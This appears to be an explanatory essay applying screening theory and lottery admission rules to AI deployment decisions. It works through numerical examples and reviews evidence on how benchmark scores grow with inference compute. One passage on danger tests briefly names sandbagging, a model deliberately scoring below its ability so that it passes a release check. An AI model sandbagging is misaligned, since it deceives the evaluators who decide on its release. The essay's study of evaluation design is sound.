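# Screening theory and AI deployment decisions when test scores depend on inference compute

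## What a test score mixes and what a deployment rule must decide

Screening theory is the branch of economics that studies how to choose among applicants when the chooser, called the principal, cannot observe the quality that matters. The principal sees only a signal, such as a test score, which applicants can work to improve. For example, a school that wants able students sees exam results that reflect both ability and preparation. Companies and governments face a similar problem when they decide whether to deploy an AI system. They rely partly on benchmark scores, which depend on both the model and how much computation it uses during the test.

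Suppose two language models each solve 60% of the tasks on a benchmark. Model A uses 100,000 tokens per task (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word), and Model B uses 10 million, a hundred times as many. These scores don't establish that A is more capable, because they don't show how it would do with 10 million tokens per task. It might solve 90% of the tasks, or it might have stopped improving long before that point, in which case the two models are about equally good for anyone who can afford to run B.

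Real pairs like this are easy to find, though published comparisons usually report dollars, which also reflect the price of each token. ARC-AGI-1 is a benchmark of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. The Decoder reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o4-mini scored 21% on it at about five cents a task, while the older o1-pro needed roughly eleven dollars for a comparable result. The gap is much wider near the top of the scale. A preview version of OpenAI's o3 reached 88% in December 2024, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), and *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*, a DeepLearning.AI news item, puts the price of an 88% score at that time at about $4,500 a task. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* lists 89.0% at two cents for a model from July 2026. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the cost of a given level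 of performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023, so one should expect equal scores at very different costs whenever models of different ages are compared on the same test.

### Skill, effort and elicitation

*Skill*, written s, is the hidden trait the principal wants to select on. For an AI system, it is capability apart from the compute spent on the test. The *effort budget*, written b, is the most effort an applicant can put into the test. For an AI system, it is the *inference compute* available for the evaluation. Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses while it works on a task, and evaluators usually count it in tokens or dollars.

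*Elicitation* is a broader term for everything people do to get a model to show what it can do in a test, including compute, tools, prompts, retries and further training. These choices can change a score a lot. ARC-AGI-3, a later benchmark in the same series, consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the same model at the same reasoning setting scored 62.7% for $26,098 with one harness (the software that connects a model to the test) and 98.6% for $17,332 with another, which preserved the model's reasoning between requests. Extra spending cannot explain the gap, because the higher-scoring run cost less. OpenAI describes a similar result with an earlier model in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

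Familiarity with the test can also inflate a score. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. A principal who wants to infer skill from a score must therefore correct for familiarity as well as compute, although compute most resembles effort in the economic model.

### How compute raises a score

The simplest way to use more compute is to let the model reason for longer before it answers. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. The model can therefore build on intermediate results, and it can switch to another line of reasoning when the current one keeps repeating itself. ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* describes refinements such as backtracking, or using a second model to grade intermediate steps.

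More compute also allows longer runs with tools. An AI agent working on a software task writes code, runs it, reads the error message and edits the code, and every round uses tokens. If the evaluator stops the run early, the agent fails a task it might have finished in two more rounds. Very long runs exceed the amount of text a model can take in at once. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) had the model replace earlier parts of the run with a summary, which let runs continue for up to 30 million tokens on one of their software benchmarks.

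Finally, a model can try more than once, either by revising and resubmitting an answer or by making several separate attempts in parallel. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a task one time in five would then succeed at least once in ten attempts about 89% of the time. Independence is a generous assumption, because a model that misunderstands a task on one attempt will tend to misunderstand it on the others. A person or program also has to pick out the right attempt. Software tests can do that for code, and a majority vote among the attempts sometimes works for short answers. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions per run, and in half of their runs they told the model whether each submission was correct, which a user with an open question could not do.

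Evaluators often combine these methods. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that the o3 preview scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1 in its low-compute configuration and 87.5% with 172 times the compute. The scores differ considerably even though the model and its skill, in any ordinary sense of the word, are the same.

### Screening and three kinds of rule

In a screening problem, the principal first announces and commits to a rule that gives each possible score a chance of acceptance. Applicants know their own skill and budget, which the principal does not, and they decide how hard to work after seeing the rule. Screening differs from ordinary statistical inference because changing the rule changes the scores applicants produce.

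Beyhaghi, Camara and colleagues (2023), in *Screening with Disadvantaged Agents*, give the version that matters here. They write about school admissions, where some students have less time and money for preparation than others. A student with skill s who puts in effort e produces the score

q = s × e, where e cannot exceed the budget b.

Because skill multiplies effort, a gifted student who does no work still scores zero, but needs less work than a weaker student to reach any score above zero. Acceptance is worth 1 to every student, and each student maximises the chance of acceptance minus the effort spent. The principal, here the school, needs students to exert effort because otherwise all scores would be zero and it could not tell anyone apart, whereas in many other models of test-taking, effort only makes scores less informative about skill.

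A rule can take several forms. The table gives the chance of acceptance at three scores under an example of each.

| Score | Cutoff rule | Stochastic rule | Non-monotone rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 80 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A *cutoff rule* accepts every score at or above a fixed level and rejects every lower one. A *stochastic rule*, or lottery, accepts some scores with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Under a *non-monotone rule*, some score has a lower chance of acceptance than a score below it. A rule can be stochastic without being non-monotone, as in the table, where the chance of acceptance never falls as the score rises. An argument for using a lottery does not automatically support preferring a lower score, or vice versa.

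If the cutoff is a score of 1, an applicant with skill 2 needs effort of 0.5 to reach it, and one with skill 1.25 needs 0.8. If both have an effort budget of 1, both stop at the cutoff, because a higher score would take more effort and bring no extra reward. The principal sees two scores of 1 and can't tell which applicant is better. If the reward at that score were less certain, the effort would be less worthwhile, and the weaker applicant would be put off first. This is the idea behind the lottery theorem of Beyhaghi and colleagues.

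### Exhibited and attainable scores

The *exhibited score* is the score an applicant produces and the principal sees. The *attainable score* is the highest score the applicant could produce by spending the whole budget. In the model, it equals skill times budget, s × b. An applicant with skill 2 and a budget of 0.5 has an attainable score of 1. If that applicant spends only 0.3, the exhibited score is 0.6.

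Much of the lottery result's appeal comes from a claim about attainable scores, meaning the scores students could get. Beyhaghi and colleagues show that a school can give a skilled student with a small budget a better chance of admission than a less skilled student who could have scored higher. The less skilled student decides that the higher score is not worth the work and never produces it. So the school can favour a student with a lower attainable score without ever rejecting a higher exhibited score for a lower one. The theorem is therefore not an argument that schools, or AI evaluators, should mark down good results, though it will look like one to a reader who confuses attainable scores with exhibited ones.

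With AI systems, an evaluator can partly measure the gap between the two scores by raising the token limit and plotting the results. The resulting *compute curve* shows the model's score against the inference compute it was allowed to use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, points out in *More compute, more capability* that if the curve is still rising when the evaluation stops, the reported score is only a lower bound.

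Counting the tokens a model spent is a poor substitute for plotting its score against its budget. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a benchmark of accounting tasks, gave five models budgets of up to $50 a task and kept them informed of how many tokens remained. At the $50 limit, the models used 64.7% of the budget on average. Raising the budget raised scores. Within any one budget, though, scores were lower on tasks where models spent more tokens, because harder tasks take more tokens and models still fail them more often. Unused budget also does not show that a model was holding back, since the model may have judged the task finished.

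In the school model, skill is the slope of a straight line from effort to score, so the more skilled of two students scores higher at every level of effort. AI models' curves of score against compute bend and flatten, and they can cross. Which model leads also depends on the unit of compute. On *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest average score at full budget. GPT-6 Astra scores highest at every token count that its own runs reach. Measured by cost, GPT-6.1 Sol scores highest from about $0.33 to about $50 an attempt. There may therefore be no single answer to which of these models is the most skilled, compute aside.

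### Good enough for the job, or too dangerous to release

Deployment tests come in two kinds, and compute matters differently in each. A *competence test* asks whether a system is good enough for a job. Examples include *OWE-Bench* and an exercise listed for November 2026 in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, in which the research group tried six models on its own work tasks and found that none met its standard for employees. In a competence test the developer wants a high score, like a student applying to a school. The relevant compute is roughly what the buyer will pay for in daily use, so a firm that plans to spend one dollar per task learns little from a score obtained at fifty dollars per task.

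A *danger test* is used to judge whether a system is too dangerous to release, for example because it could carry out a serious cyberattack. A high score counts against release, so a system passes by scoring below the mark, and a developer eager to release has a reason to want a low score. The concern is therefore understated results rather than inflated ones, including results lowered by *sandbagging*, which means deliberately scoring below one's ability.

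The relevant compute changes too, because an attacker can use more than the evaluator did. AISI runs a simulated network attack called The Last Ones that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model it tested could complete the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have seen no complete attack and might have been falsely reassured. Low-budget results are still useful for assessing danger. McFadyen and colleagues note that they indicate how accessible a capability is to actors without large resources, while high-budget results indicate what well-resourced actors could achieve.

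The school model fits competence tests far more naturally, since its applicants all want to score high.

### Three positions

The lottery position is that the principal should accept some middling scores only with a certain probability, so that trying isn't worthwhile for applicants with large budgets and little skill. The curve position is that evaluators should report scores at every level of compute, so that nobody has to guess skill from a single number. The enough-compute position is that evaluators should give every model enough compute that budgets stop mattering, and then apply an ordinary cutoff.

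McFadyen and colleagues and AISI argue for reporting curves. AISI also studies "minimum informative budgets", the point where more compute stops extending what a model can solve, and this work is a starting point for the enough-compute position. The lottery position has no such advocates in AI. Beyhaghi and colleagues do not discuss AI deployment, so the idea that their result applies to it is a hypothesis to test.

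Whether the result carries over depends first on what the principal can observe. A school cannot observe how many hours a student spent with a tutor, but an evaluator who runs the test can log every token and set the limit. Beyhaghi and colleagues prove that if all applicants have the same known budget, a plain cutoff is optimal, so a lottery cannot improve on it. Some effort may still be hidden, such as months spent tuning a model for a particular benchmark before the evaluator sees the model.

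It also depends on whether anyone behaves like the student in the screening model, weighing effort against the chance of acceptance. A developer might, but an AI model that generates tokens until it determines that a task is finished probably does not, or at least not in response to the principal's rule.

One alternative, giving every model enough compute, makes sense only if scores level off at a budget evaluators can afford. The other, reporting the whole curve of score against compute, avoids that assumption, but deployment is a yes-or-no decision, so someone still has to choose which part of the curve to base it on.

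## The case for admitting by lottery

The lottery argument is easiest to follow for a school and its applicants, before applying it to AI. Beyhaghi and colleagues prove in a short proposition that lowering the odds of admission at a given score deters less skilled applicants first, however many skill levels there are. Their main theorem describes the best possible admission rule when there are only two skill levels.

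### The model in full

In the school model, a student's score is q = s × e, with effort e at most b, and admission is worth 1. Let y(q) be the chance of admission at score q under the school's rule y. Since a score of q takes effort of q/s, a student who aims for q has the payoff

y(q) − e = y(q) − q/s.

The rules considered below never admit a score of zero, so a student who does no work has a payoff of zero. Aiming for a score q therefore makes sense only if both of these hold:

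- q/s ≤ b, so that the student can afford the effort
- q/s ≤ y(q), so that the chance of admission is worth the effort

The school gets s − τ from a student it admits, where s is the student's skill and τ is the required skill, and nothing from a student it turns away. A student with skill 1.1 is worth the same to the school whatever their test score, because extra effort on the test doesn't add to the skill the school cares about. The school knows how skill and budgets are distributed across the population, but not any individual student's skill or budget, and it chooses y to maximize its expected payoff.

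### Four applicants

Beyhaghi and colleagues use a small counterexample to show that a cutoff is not always the best rule. It sets the lower skill just above 1 and leaves the proportions of applicants open. In the four-applicant example, the lower skill is 1.1 and the higher is 2, the effort budget is 0.5 or 1, and all four combinations are equally likely. The required skill is 1.5.

| Skill | Effort budget | Attainable score | School's payoff from admitting |
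|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.55 | −0.4 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

A school that could see skill would admit only the two skilled applicants. Each makes up a quarter of the pool, so the expected payoff would be (0.5 + 0.5)/4 = 0.25, the highest possible under any rule.

In the middle of the table, the skilled applicant with the small budget can score at most 1.0, while the less skilled applicant with the large budget can reach 1.1. The less skilled applicant can therefore pass any cutoff that the skilled one can. The results for each possible cutoff are as follows.

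| Cutoff | Who gets in | School's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.55 | Everyone | (0.5 + 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.4)/4 = 0.05 |
| Above 0.55, up to 1.0 | Both skilled applicants; less skilled with budget 1 | (0.5 + 0.5 − 0.4)/4 = 0.15 |
| Above 1.0, below 1.1 | Skilled with budget 1; less skilled with budget 1 | (0.5 − 0.4)/4 = 0.025 |
| Above 1.1, below 2.0 | Skilled with budget 1 | 0.5/4 = 0.125 |

So a cutoff can achieve at most 0.15, for instance when set at 1.0. The shortfall of 0.1 comes entirely from less skilled applicants with large budgets, who make up a quarter of the pool and each lower the school's payoff by 0.4.

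But that applicant has little to gain, because reaching 1.0 takes effort of 1/1.1, or about 0.909, which leaves a payoff of 0.091. The skilled applicants need effort of 0.5, which leaves a payoff of 0.5. Suppose the school admits anyone who scores 1.0 or more with probability 0.9. The less skilled applicant's effort of 0.909 would then exceed the expected benefit of 0.9, so that applicant doesn't try. Both skilled applicants still have an expected payoff of 0.4, so they still do the work. The school's payoff is 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5)/4 = 0.225, which is already 50% more than the best cutoff gives.

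A flat 90% chance of admission is more cautious than necessary, because the skilled applicant with the large budget could easily score higher but has no reason to. A better rule admits an applicant who scores q with probability q/1.1, capped at 1, so that a higher score improves the chance of admission.

For less skilled applicants, the chance of admission at any score q up to 1.1 is q/1.1. The effort they need to reach that score is also q/1.1, so their payoff is zero. Under the model's assumptions, applicants who gain nothing by trying don't try.

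A skilled applicant's payoff at the same score is q/1.1 − q/2, or about 0.409q. It grows with the score until admission is certain at 1.1, so skilled applicants go as far towards 1.1 as their budgets allow. With a budget of 0.5, the skilled applicant reaches 1.0 and gets in with probability 1/1.1, or 0.909. With a budget of 1, the skilled applicant stops at 1.1, having spent 0.55, and is sure of a place. The school's payoff is

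(0.5 × 0.909 + 0.5 × 1)/4 ≈ 0.239.

That is about 95% of what the school would get with full information. The best cutoff gets 60%.

The lottery leaves no applicant better off than the cutoff of 1.0 does. The skilled applicant with the small budget goes from a guaranteed place to a 91% chance of one, which lowers the payoff from 0.5 to 0.409. The skilled applicant with the large budget drops from 0.5 to 0.45, because a guaranteed place now requires a higher score. The less skilled applicant with the large budget loses the payoff of 0.091 available under the cutoff. The lottery helps the school by keeping that applicant away, but it also leaves the skilled applicants worse off. It benefits the skilled applicant with the small budget only if the alternative is a cutoff above 1.1, which would shut that applicant out. The fair comparison depends on what the school would otherwise have done, and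 in this example a school limited to cutoffs would choose 1.0.

### Why lower odds put off the less skilled first

The example illustrates a general principle that Beyhaghi and colleagues call the Lotteries-in-Screening Proposition. If the school lowers the chance of admission at a score q, it raises the lowest skill among the applicants for whom q is worth reaching.

The proof takes two lines. An applicant with skill s needs effort of q/s to produce the score, and finds that worthwhile only if y(q) is at least q/s. Rearranged, the condition is

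s ≥ q / y(q).

The right-hand side is the least skill worth bringing to this score. With q fixed, a smaller y(q) makes it larger.

In the four-applicant example, at a score of 1.0, certain admission makes the effort worthwhile for anyone with a skill of at least 1. If the chance of admission is 0.9, the minimum skill rises to 1.11, just enough to exclude applicants with a skill of 1.1. At 0.5 it reaches 2, and below that the skilled applicants give up too. The lottery therefore separates the two groups when the chance of admission is from 0.5 to about 0.909. The width of this range depends on how far apart the skills are. With skills of 1.9 and 2, it would run only from 0.5 to 0.526, and the school could deter the less skilled only by turning away nearly half of the skilled applicants who came.

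A school can deter applicants by requiring a higher score or by lowering the odds of admission. In the model, an applicant does the work only if the required effort, q/s, is within their budget (q/s ≤ b) and worthwhile (q/s ≤ y(q)). A higher required score increases q/s, which makes both conditions harder to meet. It therefore discourages applicants who find the work not worth it, but it also excludes applicants who would gladly do the work and have run out of time or money. In the example, raising the required score from 1.0 to 1.05 excludes the skilled applicant with the small budget, while the less skilled applicant with the large budget stays in. Lower odds change only whether the effort is worthwhile, which depends on the applicant's skill and not on their budget.

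The proposition covers only who would be willing to produce one particular score, so it does not establish that a school should use a lottery. A school that lowers the odds of admission also turns away some of the skilled applicants it wanted. Whether a lottery is worthwhile depends on how many applicants of each kind there are and how much the school gains or loses by admitting them.

### The best rule with two levels of skill

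Beyhaghi and colleagues' main theorem settles that trade-off for a population with two skill levels, s_L below the required skill and s_H above it, and any number n of budgets. They prove that some best rule always has a shape they call a slanted stair. The chance of admission starts at zero and rises with the score at a slope of 1/s_L. It jumps upwards at most once and otherwise keeps the same slope until it reaches 1, where it stays. The rule q/1.1 is the case with no jump.

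The slope is 1/s_L because scoring one more point takes a less skilled applicant 1/s_L in effort. At this slope, the extra chance of admission from each point just offsets the effort, so less skilled applicants have no reason to raise their scores. If the line were steeper, they would raise their scores as far as their budgets allowed, and admission would again go to the well resourced. If it were flatter, the school would reduce skilled applicants' chances without deterring anyone, since less skilled applicants already had no reason to raise their scores. Each point takes skilled applicants only 1/s_H in effort, so they keep raising their scores until they run out of budget or admission is certain. Without a jump, a skilled applicant with budget b therefore gets in with probability b × s_H/s_L, or with certainty if that exceeds 1.

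This explanation depends on how ties are broken. Less skilled applicants are exactly indifferent between all the scores on the line, and the theorem assumes they choose the lowest. If those in the four-applicant example worked as hard as they could instead, the one with the small budget would get in half the time and the one with the large budget would always get in. The school's payoff would fall from 0.239 to 0.089, well below that of a plain cutoff. The school can remove the ties with only a small loss in payoff. If it admits with probability 0.9q, capped at 1, a less skilled applicant loses a little by trying at any score, since 0.9 is slightly less than 1/1.1. Skilled applicants still raise their scores, and the payoff is (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1)/4 = 0.2375. Beyhaghi and colleagues likewise defend their tie-breaking rule on the grounds that a small adjustment gets arbitrarily close to the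 same result.

The jump gives skilled applicants with small budgets a better chance, but it also lets in some of the less skilled. Under the theorem, the jump can only be at a score of zero or at the highest score some less skilled applicant can reach, so that this applicant falls just short of it. The line after the jump must reach 1 at the attainable score of some skilled applicant. With n budgets there are about n² combinations of these two choices, so a computer can try them all.

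The four-applicant example is small enough to solve by hand. The theorem rules out most of the combinations because they would need a downward jump, which leaves only three. The table shows each applicant's chance of admission.

| Rule | Skill 1.1, budget 0.5 | Skill 1.1, budget 1 | Skill 2, budget 0.5 | Skill 2, budget 1 | School's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No jump | 0 | 0 | 0.909 | 1 | 0.239 |
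| Jump just above 0 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 1 | 1 | 0.232 |
| Jump just above 0.55 | 0 | 0.591 | 1 | 1 | 0.191 |

So the rule q/1.1 gives the school 0.239, the most it can get from any rule without seeing skill. A rule with a jump just above zero would give anyone who hands in a non-blank paper at least a 9.1% chance of admission, and would guarantee admission at a score of 1.0. The school would gain 0.011 from the extra certainty for the skilled applicant with the small budget, but lose 0.018 on the two less skilled applicants.

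The jump becomes worthwhile if the lower skill is 1.4 instead of 1.1. Admitting a less skilled applicant then reduces the school's payoff by only 0.1. The less skilled are also harder to discourage, because they need less effort for any score. A cutoff at 1.0 yields 0.225, and the rule without a jump, q/1.4, yields 0.214. With a jump just above zero, the payoff is 0.236. A lottery is still best, but its advantage over the cutoff shrinks from 0.089 to 0.011. The original numbers suit the lottery unusually well, because less skilled applicants reduce the payoff a lot if admitted and are easy to discourage.

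The theorem does not need skill and budget to be independent, and in practice they rarely are. Lotteries help most when resources are concentrated among the applicants the school doesn't want. In an extreme case, half the applicants have skill 2 and a budget of 0.5, and the other half have skill 1.1 and a budget of 1, so the less skilled half can always outscore the skilled half. A cutoff of 1.0 or lower admits everyone, for a payoff of 0.05, and any higher cutoff admits no skilled applicants. The rule q/1.1 yields 0.227, and adding a jump just above zero raises this to 0.232, out of a possible 0.25.

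### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem assumes only two skill levels, which is a serious restriction. The slope of the best rule is matched to one kind of applicant, and anyone slightly more skilled gains by working for better odds. If a few applicants with skill 1.4 were added to the four-applicant example, where the required skill is 1.5, they would all work as hard as they could under the rule q/1.1. With many skill levels, the proposition still holds, so lower odds discourage the least skilled first, but the theorem no longer gives the shape of the best rule.

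The school also has to know a good deal about its applicants, above all the lower skill level, s_L. Suppose it believes s_L is 1.1 and sets the odds at q/1.1, when the true figure is 1.2. Less skilled applicants now gain slightly from every point, so they raise their scores. The one with the large budget is certain to get in, and the one with the small budget has a 55% chance. The school's payoff is 0.123, while a cutoff at 1.0 would have given it 0.175. The opposite mistake does much less harm. If the school assumes 1.2 when the truth is 1.1, it offers odds of q/1.2, the less skilled stay away, and the payoff is 0.229 instead of 0.239. A school that is unsure should therefore err towards lower odds. Still, underestimating s_L by less than 10% is enough to make the lottery worse than the simple cutoff, which is worrying wherever nobody has measured the distribution of skill.

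The model has a single applicant or, equivalently, many applicants whom the school judges separately, with no limit on places. Beyhaghi and colleagues suggest in a footnote that a school with several applicants on the same score could draw a set number of them instead of tossing a coin for each, which would make the intake's size more predictable. This suggestion does not cover real competition for places, where one applicant's effort lowers another's chances.

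The school must also stick to its rule after the scores come in, even though only a skilled applicant would score 1.0 under q/1.1. Finally, effort and skill determine the score exactly, so an applicant never misses a mark through bad luck.

### Other models of effort

Lotteries can also help when effort only disguises the applicant. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) studies people who can alter the data that a classifier sees. In one example, half the population is unqualified and has a feature value of 1, the other half is qualified and has a value of 2, and moving from 1 to 2 costs 0.5. A fixed rule ends up accepting everyone or rejecting everyone, so it gets only half the cases right. If the rule instead accepts everyone at 2 and accepts people at 1 with probability one half, moving up gains exactly what it costs, nobody moves, and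 accuracy rises to 75%. The paper also shows that such an advantage is unstable without commitment to the rule. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) goes beyond such simple cases and gives conditions under which the best randomised classifier is strictly better than the best fixed one. It is never worse, since a fixed classifier is a special case of a randomised one. Braverman and Garg also show that, under mild conditions on costs, a rule that leads nobody to alter their data achieves the best balance of accuracy and wasted effort. The school's lottery differs in that the school needs its skilled applicants to work, or it would learn nothing.

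Hidden differences in resources do not always call for a lottery, though. In *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (Qian and Yu, 2026), an employer sees each candidate's credentials and a report that the candidate can inflate, at a cost that depends on a hidden talent for inflating reports. The employer could offer a menu of admission odds that improve with the strength of the report. Qian and Yu measure success by the value of the hires minus the candidates' costs. They find that when the hidden talent varies very widely, a single demanding hurdle, with certain admission for those who clear it, does essentially as well as any menu, provided the cost of inflating a report meets a condition on how fast it grows. A cost that rises with the square of the inflation meets it. The hurdle works for much the same reason as a cutoff just above 1.1 does in the four-applicant example. Only candidates who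 are both able and well resourced clear it, so the employer turns away able candidates with fewer resources.

*Non-Market Allocation Mechanisms* (Augias and Perez-Richet, 2023) instead finds that a plain pass mark is optimal. Its applicants start with some level of a trait and can raise it before the principal sees it, at a cost that grows with the square of the improvement. The principal values the trait at its final level. If an applicant starts at −0.4, on a scale where the principal wants anyone above zero, and works up to a pass mark of 0.5, the principal gains 0.5 from accepting someone who would have been a loss before. In the school model, the less skilled applicant who works up to the cutoff is still worth −0.4.

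That difference reverses the case for discouraging effort. Augias and Perez-Richet point out that random rules in their setting give people who are already above the mark a reason to improve further. But a lottery also turns away some candidates who have made the investment, and it discourages others lower down who would have worked to reach a definite mark. They prove that these losses outweigh the gain whenever, among candidates who could profitably reach the principal's minimum, higher starting levels are no more common than lower ones. The best pass mark is above that minimum. The principal commits to rejecting some people it would be happy to have, because the higher mark makes others improve more.

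Augias and Perez-Richet stress their assumption that effort improves the trait when they compare their result with models of costly signalling, where random rules are common. Their model also differs from the school model in that nobody has a separate hidden limit on effort, so two people who start at the same level can make the same improvement. If effort in their model raised only the measured trait and left the real one unchanged, the principal could work out the largest rise anybody would be willing to work for and set the pass mark that far above the level it wants. Exactly the right people would pass, and a lottery would add nothing. The case for the school's lottery therefore requires both that effort does not make applicants better and that applicants differ, in ways the school can't see, in how much effort they can make.

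An AI developer preparing for a competence test can spend money in two ways. It can retrain the model to do the job better, which is investment in Augias and Perez-Richet's sense, and a firm pass mark encourages this. It can also run the model with a hundred times more tokens than any customer will pay for, which raises the score without changing the product. Only the second kind of spending resembles effort in the school model.

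## The case for reporting scores at every level of compute

A school uses a lottery because it cannot see how much effort its applicants put in, but an AI evaluator can log every token. In the school model, a record of effort would reveal an applicant's skill, s, which is the score divided by the effort. In the four-applicant example with a cutoff of 1.0, the skilled applicants reach the cutoff with effort of 0.5, and the less skilled applicant with the large budget reaches it with 0.909. A school that knew these figures could require a score of at least 1.5 per unit of effort. It would then admit only the two skilled applicants, for a payoff of 0.25, compared with 0.239 from the best lottery and 0.15 from the best cutoff.

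At least in the model, recording compute works better than designing a rule for when it is unknown. Published results often leave compute out. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 papers, model cards, leaderboards and announcements that reported scores on the benchmarks in their study. Of these, 42 gave no token limit, and 28 did not say how many answers the model could submit.

A single score with its token count is still not enough, because AI models don't follow q = s × e. Under that formula, a model that scores 60% with a million tokens would score 120% with two million, which is impossible. Proponents of the curve position therefore ask for scores at many token budgets.

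### Why evaluators began to raise their limits

Tight limits on inference compute used to have little effect on agents' scores. Agents lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes, so a larger budget seldom helped them succeed. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, reports that this has changed since about November 2025. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt on its private cyber tasks, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns. Older models did better with the larger budgets, and newer models improved more. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let models solve about another 8% of AISI's tasks.

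In AISI's tests, success rates rose by roughly the same amount each time the token budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is about 5.4 percentage points per doubling if the gain is spread evenly over the 4.6 doublings. At that rate, the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens. Charts of scores against compute usually have a logarithmic horizontal axis, which makes this pattern look like a steady climb. Toby Ord's Forethought essay *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* warns that people misread such charts, because steady gains on that axis require exponentially more compute.

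By July 2026 AISI had concluded that capability is "not a single score but a curve over test-time compute". It argues that showing results against compute budget lets readers distinguish a weak model from an evaluation that stopped too early. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, the AI researcher Noam Brown likewise argues that single-number benchmarks obscure trends in both capability and safety. He proposes plotting performance against compute, and wants developers' safety frameworks to account for realistic high-compute use.

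### What happened on seven benchmarks

McFadyen and colleagues provide the broadest evidence. Their main experiment tests three successive models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026. All six used the same agent software and budgets on five benchmarks. Each model attempted every task five times with feedback on its submissions and five times without. The study also includes existing AISI data on two cyber benchmarks. Those runs all had feedback and covered a partly different set, bringing the number of models to twelve.

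The table gives the average gain from the largest budget in common use to the study's cap. The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases in budget that produced it.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Gain in points, with spread | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 12 | 1M | 10M | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
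| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5M | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | up to 7.3M | 10M | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | up to 16M | 30M | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10M | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Capture-the-flag (short hacking tasks) | 71 | – | 50M | – | – |
| The Last Ones (simulated network attack) | 1 | – | 100M | – | – |

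The spread of gains across models matters as much as the averages. On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the spread is nearly as large as the average gain, so extra compute helped some models a great deal and others hardly at all. FrontierMath also has only twelve tasks here, so each task is worth 8.3 points and the average gain of 11.7 points amounts to about 1.4 tasks.

The raw gains are hard to compare because the budget rose 78-fold for Humanity's Last Exam but only 37% for TerminalBench. Per tenfold increase in budget, TerminalBench gained about nine points, more than Humanity's Last Exam. That figure is rough, because TerminalBench normally limits time instead of tokens and McFadyen and colleagues had to estimate an equivalent token limit. But they also found that all six models' scores on TerminalBench were still rising at the cap, as were all ten models' scores on the capture-the-flag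 tasks. They counted a curve as still rising if its gain over the last doubling before the cap put it on course for at least one point per tenfold increase. TerminalBench's small raw gain mostly reflects how much compute evaluators already allow. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

One long run supplies every point on these curves, so there is no need for a separate run at each token budget. The researchers note how many tokens a model had used when it first submitted a correct answer, then count the run as a failure at smaller budgets and a success at larger ones. This makes the scores less realistic, because a run keeps its credit even if the model later replaces the correct answer with a wrong one, and without feedback a user would not know which submission to trust. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last submission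 in the runs without feedback, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell furthest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then abandoned it, and did not fall at all on SWE-Bench Pro.

METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, raises another difficulty in a July 2026 note. An agent that knows it has a day may plan differently from one that knows it has a week. The early part of a long run can therefore understate how well the agent would have done if it had known from the start that its budget was small. A curve from one long run is comparable to a curve from separate runs at different budgets only if the agent's expectations about its budget don't affect its work.

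### Why AISI's own figures differ

AISI's July post reports gains that seem much larger than those in the table. According to the post, raising budgets from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, and by about 22% on mathematical and academic tasks (with a cap of 5 million for Humanity's Last Exam). For software, much of the difference arises because the table starts at higher budgets, 7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench and 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro. At those budgets, models had already made most of the gains that AISI counts.

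That cannot explain Humanity's Last Exam, where the table starts lower, at 64,000 tokens. Since these curves never fall, the gain from 64,000 tokens must be at least as large as the gain from 1 million. FrontierMath gained only 11.7 points between 1 million and 10 million, so combining the two benchmarks would not produce 22 points either. AISI's percentages are therefore probably relative. Models solved about 42% of Humanity's Last Exam at the cap, so a relative improvement of 22% would mean they started at about 34% and gained 7.5 points, which is well within the 11.9.

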